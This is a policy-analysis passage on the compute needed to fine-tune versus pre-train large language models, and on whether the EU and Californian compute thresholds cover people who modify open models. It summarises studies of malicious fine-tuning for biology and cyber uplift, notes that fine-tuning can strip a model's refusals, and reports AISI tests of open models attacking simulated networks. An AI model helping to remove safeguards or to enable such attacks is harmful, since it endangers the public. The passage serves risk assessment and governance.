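*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of adapter methods, describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reasoning improved substantially after about $9 worth of reinforcement learning with adapters.

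How closely the training data matches the task matters more than how much of it there is. In Biderman and colleagues' tests, billions of tokens of mathematical web pages raised the score on school math problems to at most 29%, while 103 million tokens of questions and answers raised it to 64%. Those questions included reworded versions of problems from the test's training set. A high score after such a run shows that the model has become good at this kind of problem, but it may not have improved at much else.

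*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on this sort of job. Each agent gets one H100 for ten hours and must raise a model's score on one of seven tests. The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a system for such jobs. The rules forbid training on the test questions, and an agent that breaks them gets the original model's score. Without such a rule, it would be hard to tell a better model from one that had memorised the answers.

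### OpenAI's worst-case study

For oversight, the worrying case is someone fine-tuning an open model to cause serious harm. OpenAI studied this case before its August 2025 release of GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Yuan and colleagues later trained on a single H200. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how capable a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training software and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, far more than the example run's one GPU for a day.

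The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

In biology, the fine-tuned model was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests another open model already performed nearly as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. Further training can weaken an open model's refusals, and part of the biology gain came from this rather than greater ability.

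In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. Scores on the hardest set of security puzzles rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, in which the original model had already been trained extensively. This fits the elicitation view, since the attacker's extra training had little left to bring out.

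Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biological abilities but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group found the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although SecureBio, an outside organisation, helped run some of the biology tests. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models, so those models probably looked weaker than they could be. Still, the study is useful as an upper estimate of what small runs can achieve. If OpenAI's own methods and a large budget barely improved the model at cybersecurity, one GPU for a day would probably not have done much better.

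### How newer open models change the picture

The study's conclusion applies to one model and to the competitors available in August 2025. Open models have since improved a great deal without any help from attackers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

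In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the test together. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 well below the newest closed models.

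The 2025 and 2026 tests used different simulated networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But going from completing no attacks to successfully attacking weakly defended systems is a much larger improvement than any that fine-tuning produced in OpenAI's study. An attacker in 2026 would gain more by downloading a newer model than by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-120B.

Some newer models also have few safeguards before any fine-tuning. In tests by the safety organisation SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

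OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning added little may not apply to these models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the models it tested, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. A stronger model may also have more hidden ability for fine-tuning to bring out. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to the one before. Judging a release only by how much it differs from existing open models would miss this gradual increase.

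### Behaviour, narrow skill and general ability

Changing a model's behaviour, such as its tone, its format or the role it plays, takes the least training. Dettmers and colleagues' chatbot needed at most about 15 million tokens, which the example set-up would process in about seven hours. Adapters are good enough for this. When Biderman and colleagues trained on a broad mix of instructions and conversations, even adapters with low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

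Improving a narrow skill takes tens of millions of tokens of closely matched examples, or a few thousand answers that a program can score. The example run is large enough for that. How far the skill can improve depends mainly on what the original model could already do and whether the developer has worked solutions from a better model. Teaching a less familiar subject from raw text takes much longer. The Llama-2 tests used 20 billion tokens of code, which would take the example GPU 400 days to process.

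Giving a model new general ability takes far more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement in performance, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model pre-trained on 14 trillion tokens, that means training on about 2 trillion more. At the speed of the example run, one GPU would need 110 years to train a 72-billion-parameter model on that much text.

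## Can the same techniques train a frontier model from scratch?

Memory-saving techniques let one GPU fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model because the job needs a lot of memory but only about a day of arithmetic. Pre-training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) also takes a lot of memory, but the bigger obstacle is the amount of arithmetic, which these techniques don't reduce.

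### How long one GPU would take

At 250 trillion operations per second, one GPU would need about 1,270 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and about 12,700 years to perform 10^26. To finish in six months, a developer would need about 2,500 GPUs for the smaller run and 25,000 for the larger, even if the chips lost no time exchanging data. The larger number of GPUs is closer to current practice. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train.

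Better software can't close this gap, because even an H100 running constantly at its peak 16-bit speed would take 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic might halve that time.

A real training run gives similar numbers. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained at a Swiss supercomputing centre on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, and the developers estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. The first figure implies that each GPU averaged about 310 trillion operations per second, and the second implies about 210 trillion. At 250 trillion, a single GPU would need about 850 years. The training state would fit in one server's host memory, at 840 gigabytes (12 bytes per parameter), so memory would not prevent the run.

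The number of GPUs that a run needs is therefore the larger of two figures:

memory needed / memory per GPU

total operations / operations one GPU performs in the time available

Memory-saving techniques lower only the first.

### GaLore and low-rank pre-training

LoRA saves memory by freezing the original weights, which is no use in pre-training, where the weights start out random. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, found a way to train all the weights while keeping smaller records for the optimizer. For each weight matrix, a training step goes like this:

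1. The system computes the gradient G, a table as large as the weight matrix.
2. It multiplies G by a thin projection matrix P, which keeps only the r strongest directions in the gradient. The result has r rows instead of thousands.
3. Adam keeps its two averages for this small table and calculates an update from them.
4. The system uses P again to expand the update to full size and applies it to the weights.

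For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 1,024, Adam's averages shrink from 33.6 million numbers to 8.4 million, and P adds another 4.2 million. The method recalculates P from the current gradient every few hundred steps, so over a long run the weights can change in many more than r directions, whereas a single LoRA adapter stays limited to r.

GaLore made it possible to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. Pre-training this model normally takes at least 58 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-bit version of GaLore used 18. But Zhao and colleagues trained the model on only 19.7 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. At 60 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of each 4090 in the SlideDP tests, one card would need more than five months for even this short run.

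*GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the largest published low-rank run, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 500 billion tokens using 256 H100s. The run required about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That would take 2.7 years on one GPU running at 250 trillion operations per second, or about 11 years on one RTX 4090.

Su and colleagues also had to make GaLore faster. The standard method took up to 20 minutes to calculate new projections for the whole model. At one update every 500 steps, this would have added up to 13 days over the run. An approximate method was 15 times as fast and gave equally good results.

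GaLore's error on unseen text was slightly higher than ordinary 8-bit Adam's for the first 150 billion tokens, then lower for a while, and about the same at the end. This is better evidence that GaLore works at this scale than the two models' similar benchmark scores, many of which were close to what guessing would give (both got 33% on a test with three possible answers). In one comparison, with an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, GaLore saved a modest amount of memory, using 72.8 gigabytes per GPU while ordinary Adam used 77.6.

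Other low-rank methods save more. *LOST* (2025), which builds each weight matrix from a low-rank part and a sparse (mostly zero) part, reports that such methods cut memory use by nearly half. But discarding part of the gradient can keep training from converging to the solution. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (2025) gives a simple regression problem where this happens to GaLore combined with Muon, a newer optimizer, but not to a corrected version.

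Research on these methods has stayed at a small scale. *MoARa* (Kim and Kwak, 2026) improved GaLore by giving different parts of the model different ranks, and reached the same quality in 37% fewer steps. Its largest model had 7 billion parameters, the same as GaLore's in 2024.

### Offloading in large pre-training runs

Offloading has been used in much larger runs. At the small end, *LLMQ* (2025) shows that a 16-gigabyte gaming card, the RTX 5060 Ti, can train a 7-billion-parameter model if most of the training state is moved to host memory. Without offloading, the same card ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters.

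The largest offloaded pre-training run with detailed published figures is probably the one in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot AI trained this mixture-of-experts model, with 1.04 trillion parameters and about 32 billion used per token, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The weights and gradients took about 6 terabytes, spread over groups of 256 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That left too little memory for the activations, so the system recomputed the ones that took little compute to recalculate, stored some others in 8 bits and moved the rest to host memory. The transfers took place while the GPUs were computing. Moonshot used the same combination for K2's successor, according to a passage of its technical report quoted in *Kimi K2.5*, a page of notes on that model.

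The K2 system could run on any multiple of 256 GPUs, and with only 256 it could also move some of the optimizer's data to host memory. Kimi Team don't say how many GPUs they used. At 250 trillion operations per second each, 256 GPUs would have taken about a year and a half to train K2, so Moonshot probably used more.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar but smaller run. The model has 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active per token, and the company trained it on 12.5 trillion tokens with Nvidia's B200 GPUs, using about 10^24 FLOP. After each step, the system moves the optimizer's data to host memory. It brings most of the data back layer by layer during the next backward pass, so the GPUs rarely wait for it. This method and the B200's larger memory let Motif avoid splitting the model's layers among different groups of GPUs, which leaves some GPUs idle for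 part of each step.

Offloading can add very little training time on a large cluster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that moving the optimizer's data off the GPUs slowed DeepSeek-V3 by at most about 2%, on 256 H100s with texts of at least 16,000 tokens. Saving memory helps developers at this scale use a cluster more efficiently, but they still need one.

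The following table applies the two formulas to these runs. It assumes 80-gigabyte GPUs running at 250 trillion operations per second and 16 bytes of training state per parameter, excluding activations. The developers' real hardware and optimizers differed.

| Run | Operations (FLOP) | GPUs to hold the training state | GPUs to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example fine-tuning run, 72 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^19 | 15 | 1 |
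| GaLore 2, 7 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 | 2 | 6 |
| Motif 3, 314 billion | 9.9 × 10^23 | 63 | 250 |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 208 | 760 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 14 | 1,700 |

Of the jobs considered here, only fine-tuning needs more GPUs for memory than for speed, so memory savings can bring only fine-tuning down to a single GPU. Even if offloading reduced the memory requirement for Apertus from 14 GPUs to one, the developers would still need 1,700 to finish training in six months.

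### Algorithmic progress

Pre-training could still become feasible for small developers if better algorithms reduced the number of operations needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this number falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Algorithms would have to become about 2,500 times as efficient for one GPU to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in six months. That would take just over seven years if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 per year, and just under two years at a factor of 60. For a cluster of 16 GPUs, it would take about four and a half years or 15 months, respectively. An older estimate, that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, implies a factor of 2.5 per year, at which the one-GPU run would be eight and a half years away. These estimates assume that chips don't get faster and that methods developed on large clusters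 work just as well on small ones.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considers how this would affect a proposed international agreement to restrain AI. Governments would ban training above a set number of operations and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres. As algorithms improved, a developer could train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the limit, so governments would have to lower the limit. Later, the same training would fit on clusters too small to be monitored. If a single consumer GPU were ever enough, Barnett argues, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible. Barnett considers this progress almost impossible to reverse and wants governments to act early, because nobody knows how capable a model will be before someone trains it.

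The paper lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to choose restraint, and memory savings aren't among them. For training from scratch, that omission seems justified. Suppose better algorithms had cut a 10^25 FLOP run to what one GPU can do in six months, and the model had 72 billion parameters. With standard methods, the training state would fill fifteen GPUs, which would finish in 12 days. Offloading would let someone use one GPU and wait six months instead. Using one GPU instead of fifteen could help someone avoid notice, but only after algorithms had removed the need for the other 2,500 GPUs.

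Memory savings may also speed up algorithmic progress a little by making it easier to train sparser mixture-of-experts models, which use a smaller share of their experts at a time and can need fewer operations to train. In small experiments, Kimi Team compared models with different ratios of total experts to experts in use. A model with a ratio of 48 reached a given error with 1.69 times fewer operations than one with a ratio of 8, but it had to store far more experts.

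### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Motif Technologies, for example, trained seven specialist versions of its model, in areas such as mathematics and software engineering, and then trained a single student to combine their skills. The student can learn a skill with fewer operations than it took to develop, because it learns from the outputs of a model that already has that skill. Ansari lists distillation as one way to get around a compute threshold.

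A related method is to have a model rewrite the training text. Kimi Team trained an early version of K2 on either the same encyclopedia text ten times or ten rewritten versions once each. The model answered 23.8% of questions on a factual test correctly after training on the repeated text and 28.9% after training on the rewrites.

Memory savings can help fit the student, and perhaps the teacher, on a few GPUs. But training a student from scratch still takes six operations per parameter for every token. In six months, one GPU could train a 7-billion-parameter student on about 94 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Motif used. Distillation on a small budget therefore works best when the student is already a capable open model, which makes it a kind of fine-tuning.

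### More computation when the model is used

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more work on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in this computation is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation per question might then perform like one pre-trained with nearly 10^27:

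24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The estimate could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28, because the research behind it puts the exchange rate between 0.5 and 1. Ord also notes that many methods stop helping beyond a certain point and that the gains are largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

Quantization lets a large model run on fewer GPUs, but the extra computation still takes time. If one GPU normally answers a question in ten seconds, 10,000 times the computation would take about 28 hours. Someone with a single GPU could wait that long for answers to a few important questions, but not for everyday use.

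### Adapting a model and reproducing one

"Retraining" a frontier model can mean adapting an existing one or producing an equivalent from scratch. Memory-saving techniques have made it much easier to adapt a model on little hardware, but they have barely changed what it takes to reproduce one. Pre-training Apertus took about 312,000 times as many operations as the example run, even though the two models are almost the same size.

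Adaptation still matters for Barnett's argument because the paper's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm. Once such a model's weights are public, people can modify it without the thousands of GPUs used to pre-train it, and memory-saving techniques help determine how many people have the hardware to do so.

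## Do FLOP thresholds catch fine-tuned models?

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to identify the most capable models, but someone can fine-tune such a model into one about as capable with a tiny fraction of the compute. A threshold covers that person only if the law counts the original training toward their total. The EU's threshold is about 460,000 times the 2.16 × 10^19 FLOP used in the example run alone, and California's is about 4.6 million times that amount. Both the EU and California add up each developer's own training, but neither holds a small modifier responsible for training that someone else did.

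### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

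The 10^25 FLOP threshold is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The Commission also considers a model to be the same model after any later changes by its original developer. So a developer can't stay under the threshold by doing a smaller pre-training run and a lot of fine-tuning.

The Act doesn't say when an outsider who modifies a model becomes its provider. The Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

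The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of text takes more operations on a larger model. For an ordinary dense model, the number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier becomes a provider after fully fine-tuning the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

If Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, the figure usually given for the Qwen2.5 series, the calculation is:

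6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 120,000 times the example run. One GPU would need about 330 years to reach that. The modifier would have to train on 6 trillion tokens instead of 50 million.

The Commission intended the limit to be high. Its guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach it and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that small changes shouldn't burden them with all the obligations.

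If the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets a much lower limit, equal to a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Under the lower figure, a modifier of a 72-billion-parameter model would become a provider after about 1,500 example runs, which eight GPUs could complete in a little over six months. Modifiers can therefore come under the law sooner when a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, although published parameter and token counts are usually enough to estimate it.

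Most modifiers who become providers need to document only their own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

### Gaps in the EU rule

The one-third rule leaves a gap for models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. An outsider could add 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the 72-billion-parameter model, which is less than a third of the original compute but brings the total to slightly more than 10^25. If one company had done all the training, the law would presume systemic risk, but the outsider would normally not count as the provider of the resulting model. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The gap matters mainly to companies with large clusters, because 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take one GPU about 290 years.

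For small runs, a bigger problem is that compute is a poor measure of some changes. Weakening the refusals of a model that already has dangerous abilities could greatly change the risk with very little compute. The Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, might cover this. But according to its FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the specific condition is the one-third rule. Someone well below a third would have good reason to assume the duties didn't apply.

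The Act's duties also depend on a model reaching the market. The Commission counts a company's internal use as reaching the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A person who fine-tunes a model at home to plan a cyberattack is not providing a general-purpose model under this definition. That person may be breaking other laws, but a compute threshold wouldn't expose them.

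The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 (European Parliament Research, 2025, *AI Act*, timeline updated October 2026). Providers of models already on the market by August 2025, such as Qwen2.5-72B, have until August 2027 to comply.

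Early enforcement has focused on large developers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The one-third rule may still change, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### Which operations count?

Checkpointing every layer raises the number of operations in a run by a third, and adapters lower it by a third. The Commission lists recomputed activations among the operations that developers need not count, so only the saving from adapters affects the total:

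| Example run | Operations performed | Operations counted in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.16 × 10^19 | 2.16 × 10^19 |
| Full fine-tuning with checkpointing | 2.88 × 10^19 | 2.16 × 10^19 |
| Adapters | 1.44 × 10^19 | 1.44 × 10^19 |
| Adapters with checkpointing | 2.16 × 10^19 | 1.44 × 10^19 |

The Commission's list of exclusions applies to cumulative compute, the measure it uses for models with systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Read literally, that could include the compute used to recompute activations, since the chip uses them to calculate gradients, though it would be odd for the narrower measure to include compute that the broader one excludes.

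Training adapters takes fewer operations per token, so someone training the 72-billion-parameter model this way would reach the one-third limit after 9 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion. Quantization doesn't change the total, because the Commission counts every operation the same whether the chip works in 4 bits or 32.

One reason to exclude recomputation from the compute count is that it doesn't improve the model. If it were counted, a developer with less memory would report up to a third more compute than another who trained an identical model on identical data. Counting it, however, makes reports easier to check. An inspector can calculate the total operations performed by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and measured speed, but would have to rely on the developer's account of how many were repeats.

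California's law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations but does not address recomputation. Suppose a training run needs 8 × 10^25 operations without recomputation, and the developer recomputes every layer. The chips then perform about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, while a count based only on the model and data would be under it. The difference could decide whether the law covers a frontier developer, but it is irrelevant to someone with one GPU.

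### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model.

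The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. Most duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents.

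Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold, so the company is a frontier developer. Now suppose the company releases the weights after pre-training, and a second company does the reinforcement learning. The finished model still meets the definition of a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer.

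As with the EU's gap, only organisations with a lot of hardware can use this one, because the second company's share would take one GPU about 2,500 years. The example run falls outside the law even if it started from a frontier model, because the person fine-tuning the model has used less than a four-millionth of the required compute.

The legislature knew that the threshold would miss some risks, and wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered. Outsiders can often estimate an open-weight model's original training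 compute from published figures, but a private fine-tuning run leaves no such public record.

California may soon add to SB 53. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend measures such as mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdown. The state announced its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Stricter duties for frontier developers wouldn't bring small modifiers under the law unless its definitions also changed.

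### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes both as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. New York's law, the RAISE Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act ties safety duties to cumulative training compute, and its implementing decree also sets the threshold at 10^26.

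Whether the law covers someone who modifies a model depends largely on whose compute counts as "cumulative". If the term meant all the training a model had ever received, a single day of fine-tuning on a model above 10^26 FLOP could bring the modifier under the law. If it means only the modifier's own training, even a very large fine-tuning run would usually be below the threshold. The example run is below it on either reading, because the training of the 72-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuning total only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

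### Earlier US rules

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, as the first government rule to include a compute threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above that level, though about 20 appeared to be above the EU's threshold. The order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have pre-trained a model with just under 10^26 operations, continued training it on general data and argued that the extra training was fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before anyone had settled the question.

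California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, dealt with modified models in more detail. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", a category that linked it to the original.

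The 3 × 10^25 limit was about 1.4 million times the example run. The bill also had a loophole that SB 53 closed for developers who fine-tune their own models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning would apparently have counted only if the starting model was already covered, so someone could have added any amount of fine-tuning to a 10^25 model without producing a covered model. Newsom vetoed the bill and questioned in his veto message whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations at all, rather than on a system's risks.

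A third approach was to control the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category, ECCN 4E091, for certain model weights as part of a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export controls could help keep closed models from spreading but could do little to stop people from fine-tuning open ones.

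The table below compares the main limits for someone modifying another developer's model. The last column assumes the example GPU runs at 250 trillion operations per second.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training by the modifier before the rule applies | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, one-third rule | In force | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-billion-parameter model | 330 years |
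| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | 12,700 years |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, if fine-tuning counted at all | 12,700 years |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 3 × 10^25, on a model already covered | 3,800 years |

### Should fine-tuning count above 15%?

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower threshold than the Commission's. They recommended that the US add fine-tuning compute to a model's total only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining.

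They based the figure on *Chinchilla*, a 2022 paper on how a model's error falls as developers use more compute. The error varied by about 1% between otherwise similar measurements, so they took a 2% fall as the smallest that was clearly more than noise. In their version of the scaling law, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The compute needed for a 2% fall is then:

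0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Halving it would give 31%, close to the Commission's one-third. More importantly, the calculation gives the amount of extra training needed to measurably improve a model's predictions in general. A model can become much better at one task while its average error hardly changes, or even while it gets worse at other tasks.

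Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of models before and after fine-tuning. Two were fine-tuned to follow instructions and one on mathematics. Test scores changed considerably, even though fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute each time. They also cite an exceptional case in which a different training objective greatly improved a model's performance on various tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

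Smaller runs can also have large effects. Biderman and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B's score on school math problems to 64% by training it on 103 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion Meta had used to pre-train it. Even with ten passes over the data, this training would have used about 0.05% of the original compute, or 1/300 of the proposed limit. The example run comes to 0.0003% of the original compute.

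For the 72-billion-parameter model, 15% of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 150 years on one GPU. The exception, which uses 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, would take one GPU one to ten years, but 16 GPUs could finish the smallest of these runs in about three weeks. So the kind of fine-tuning most likely to produce new general abilities with little compute is probably impractical on one GPU but feasible for a small company, and the 15% rule would miss it.

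This objection is weaker if the rule is meant to stop large developers from avoiding a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rule would treat equally capable models alike and that regulators could realistically enforce it, since fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations. They estimate that fine-tuning a 10^26-operation model enough to cross the limit would cost more than $15 million, so individuals and research centres wouldn't have to worry about it. Even for that purpose, though, California's approach is simpler and stricter. A developer that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed 10^26 under SB 53, whereas the 15% rule would ignore the fine-tuning.

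Distillation is harder to measure under any of these rules, because much of the compute behind the student's skills went into training its teacher. The Commission counts the operations a teacher uses to generate private training data for a model with systemic risk, including data the developer later discards, but it doesn't count the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses another model this way. Even with ten times the compute, the example run would use only 1/12,000 of the EU's one-third limit.

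### Are compute thresholds still worth having?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. In their view, compute can identify models that may deserve attention, and regulators can then decide what to require based on what those models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes a similar position and lists the practical advantages. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, regulators can check it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities. A model's abilities can't be tested before it is trained.

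Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls current thresholds short-sighted. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, one of Hooker's objections is that thresholds miss the many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold encourages developers to stay just below it without necessarily making their models less dangerous.

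Small fine-tuning runs don't settle this dispute, because one reason for using a threshold is to spare small developers. It matters more whether the threshold catches the right original models. Pre-training the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 took less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so someone could fine-tune a very large, capable model that never triggered the presumption of systemic risk. This supports Hooker's side, at least when the threshold is fixed. Defenders can reply that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

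If the original model is covered, its developer has to assess some of the risk from small modifications before releasing it. This fits the Commission's reasoning that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change after a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute, which implies that the provider can at least partly foresee the effect of smaller ones.

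Lowering the threshold far enough to directly cover whoever modifies a model would be impractical. At 2 × 10^19 FLOP, it would apply to anyone who ran one data-centre GPU for a day. Hugging Face's public collection alone held more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and Pistillo and Villalobos consider fine-tuning too widespread for regulators to track. One proposed treaty has a separate limit for fine-tuning, but any limit on operations is hard to enforce at this scale, because the regulator would have to learn about a run on a single machine from someone who may have strong reasons not to report it.

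## Do chip-count thresholds catch fine-tuning?

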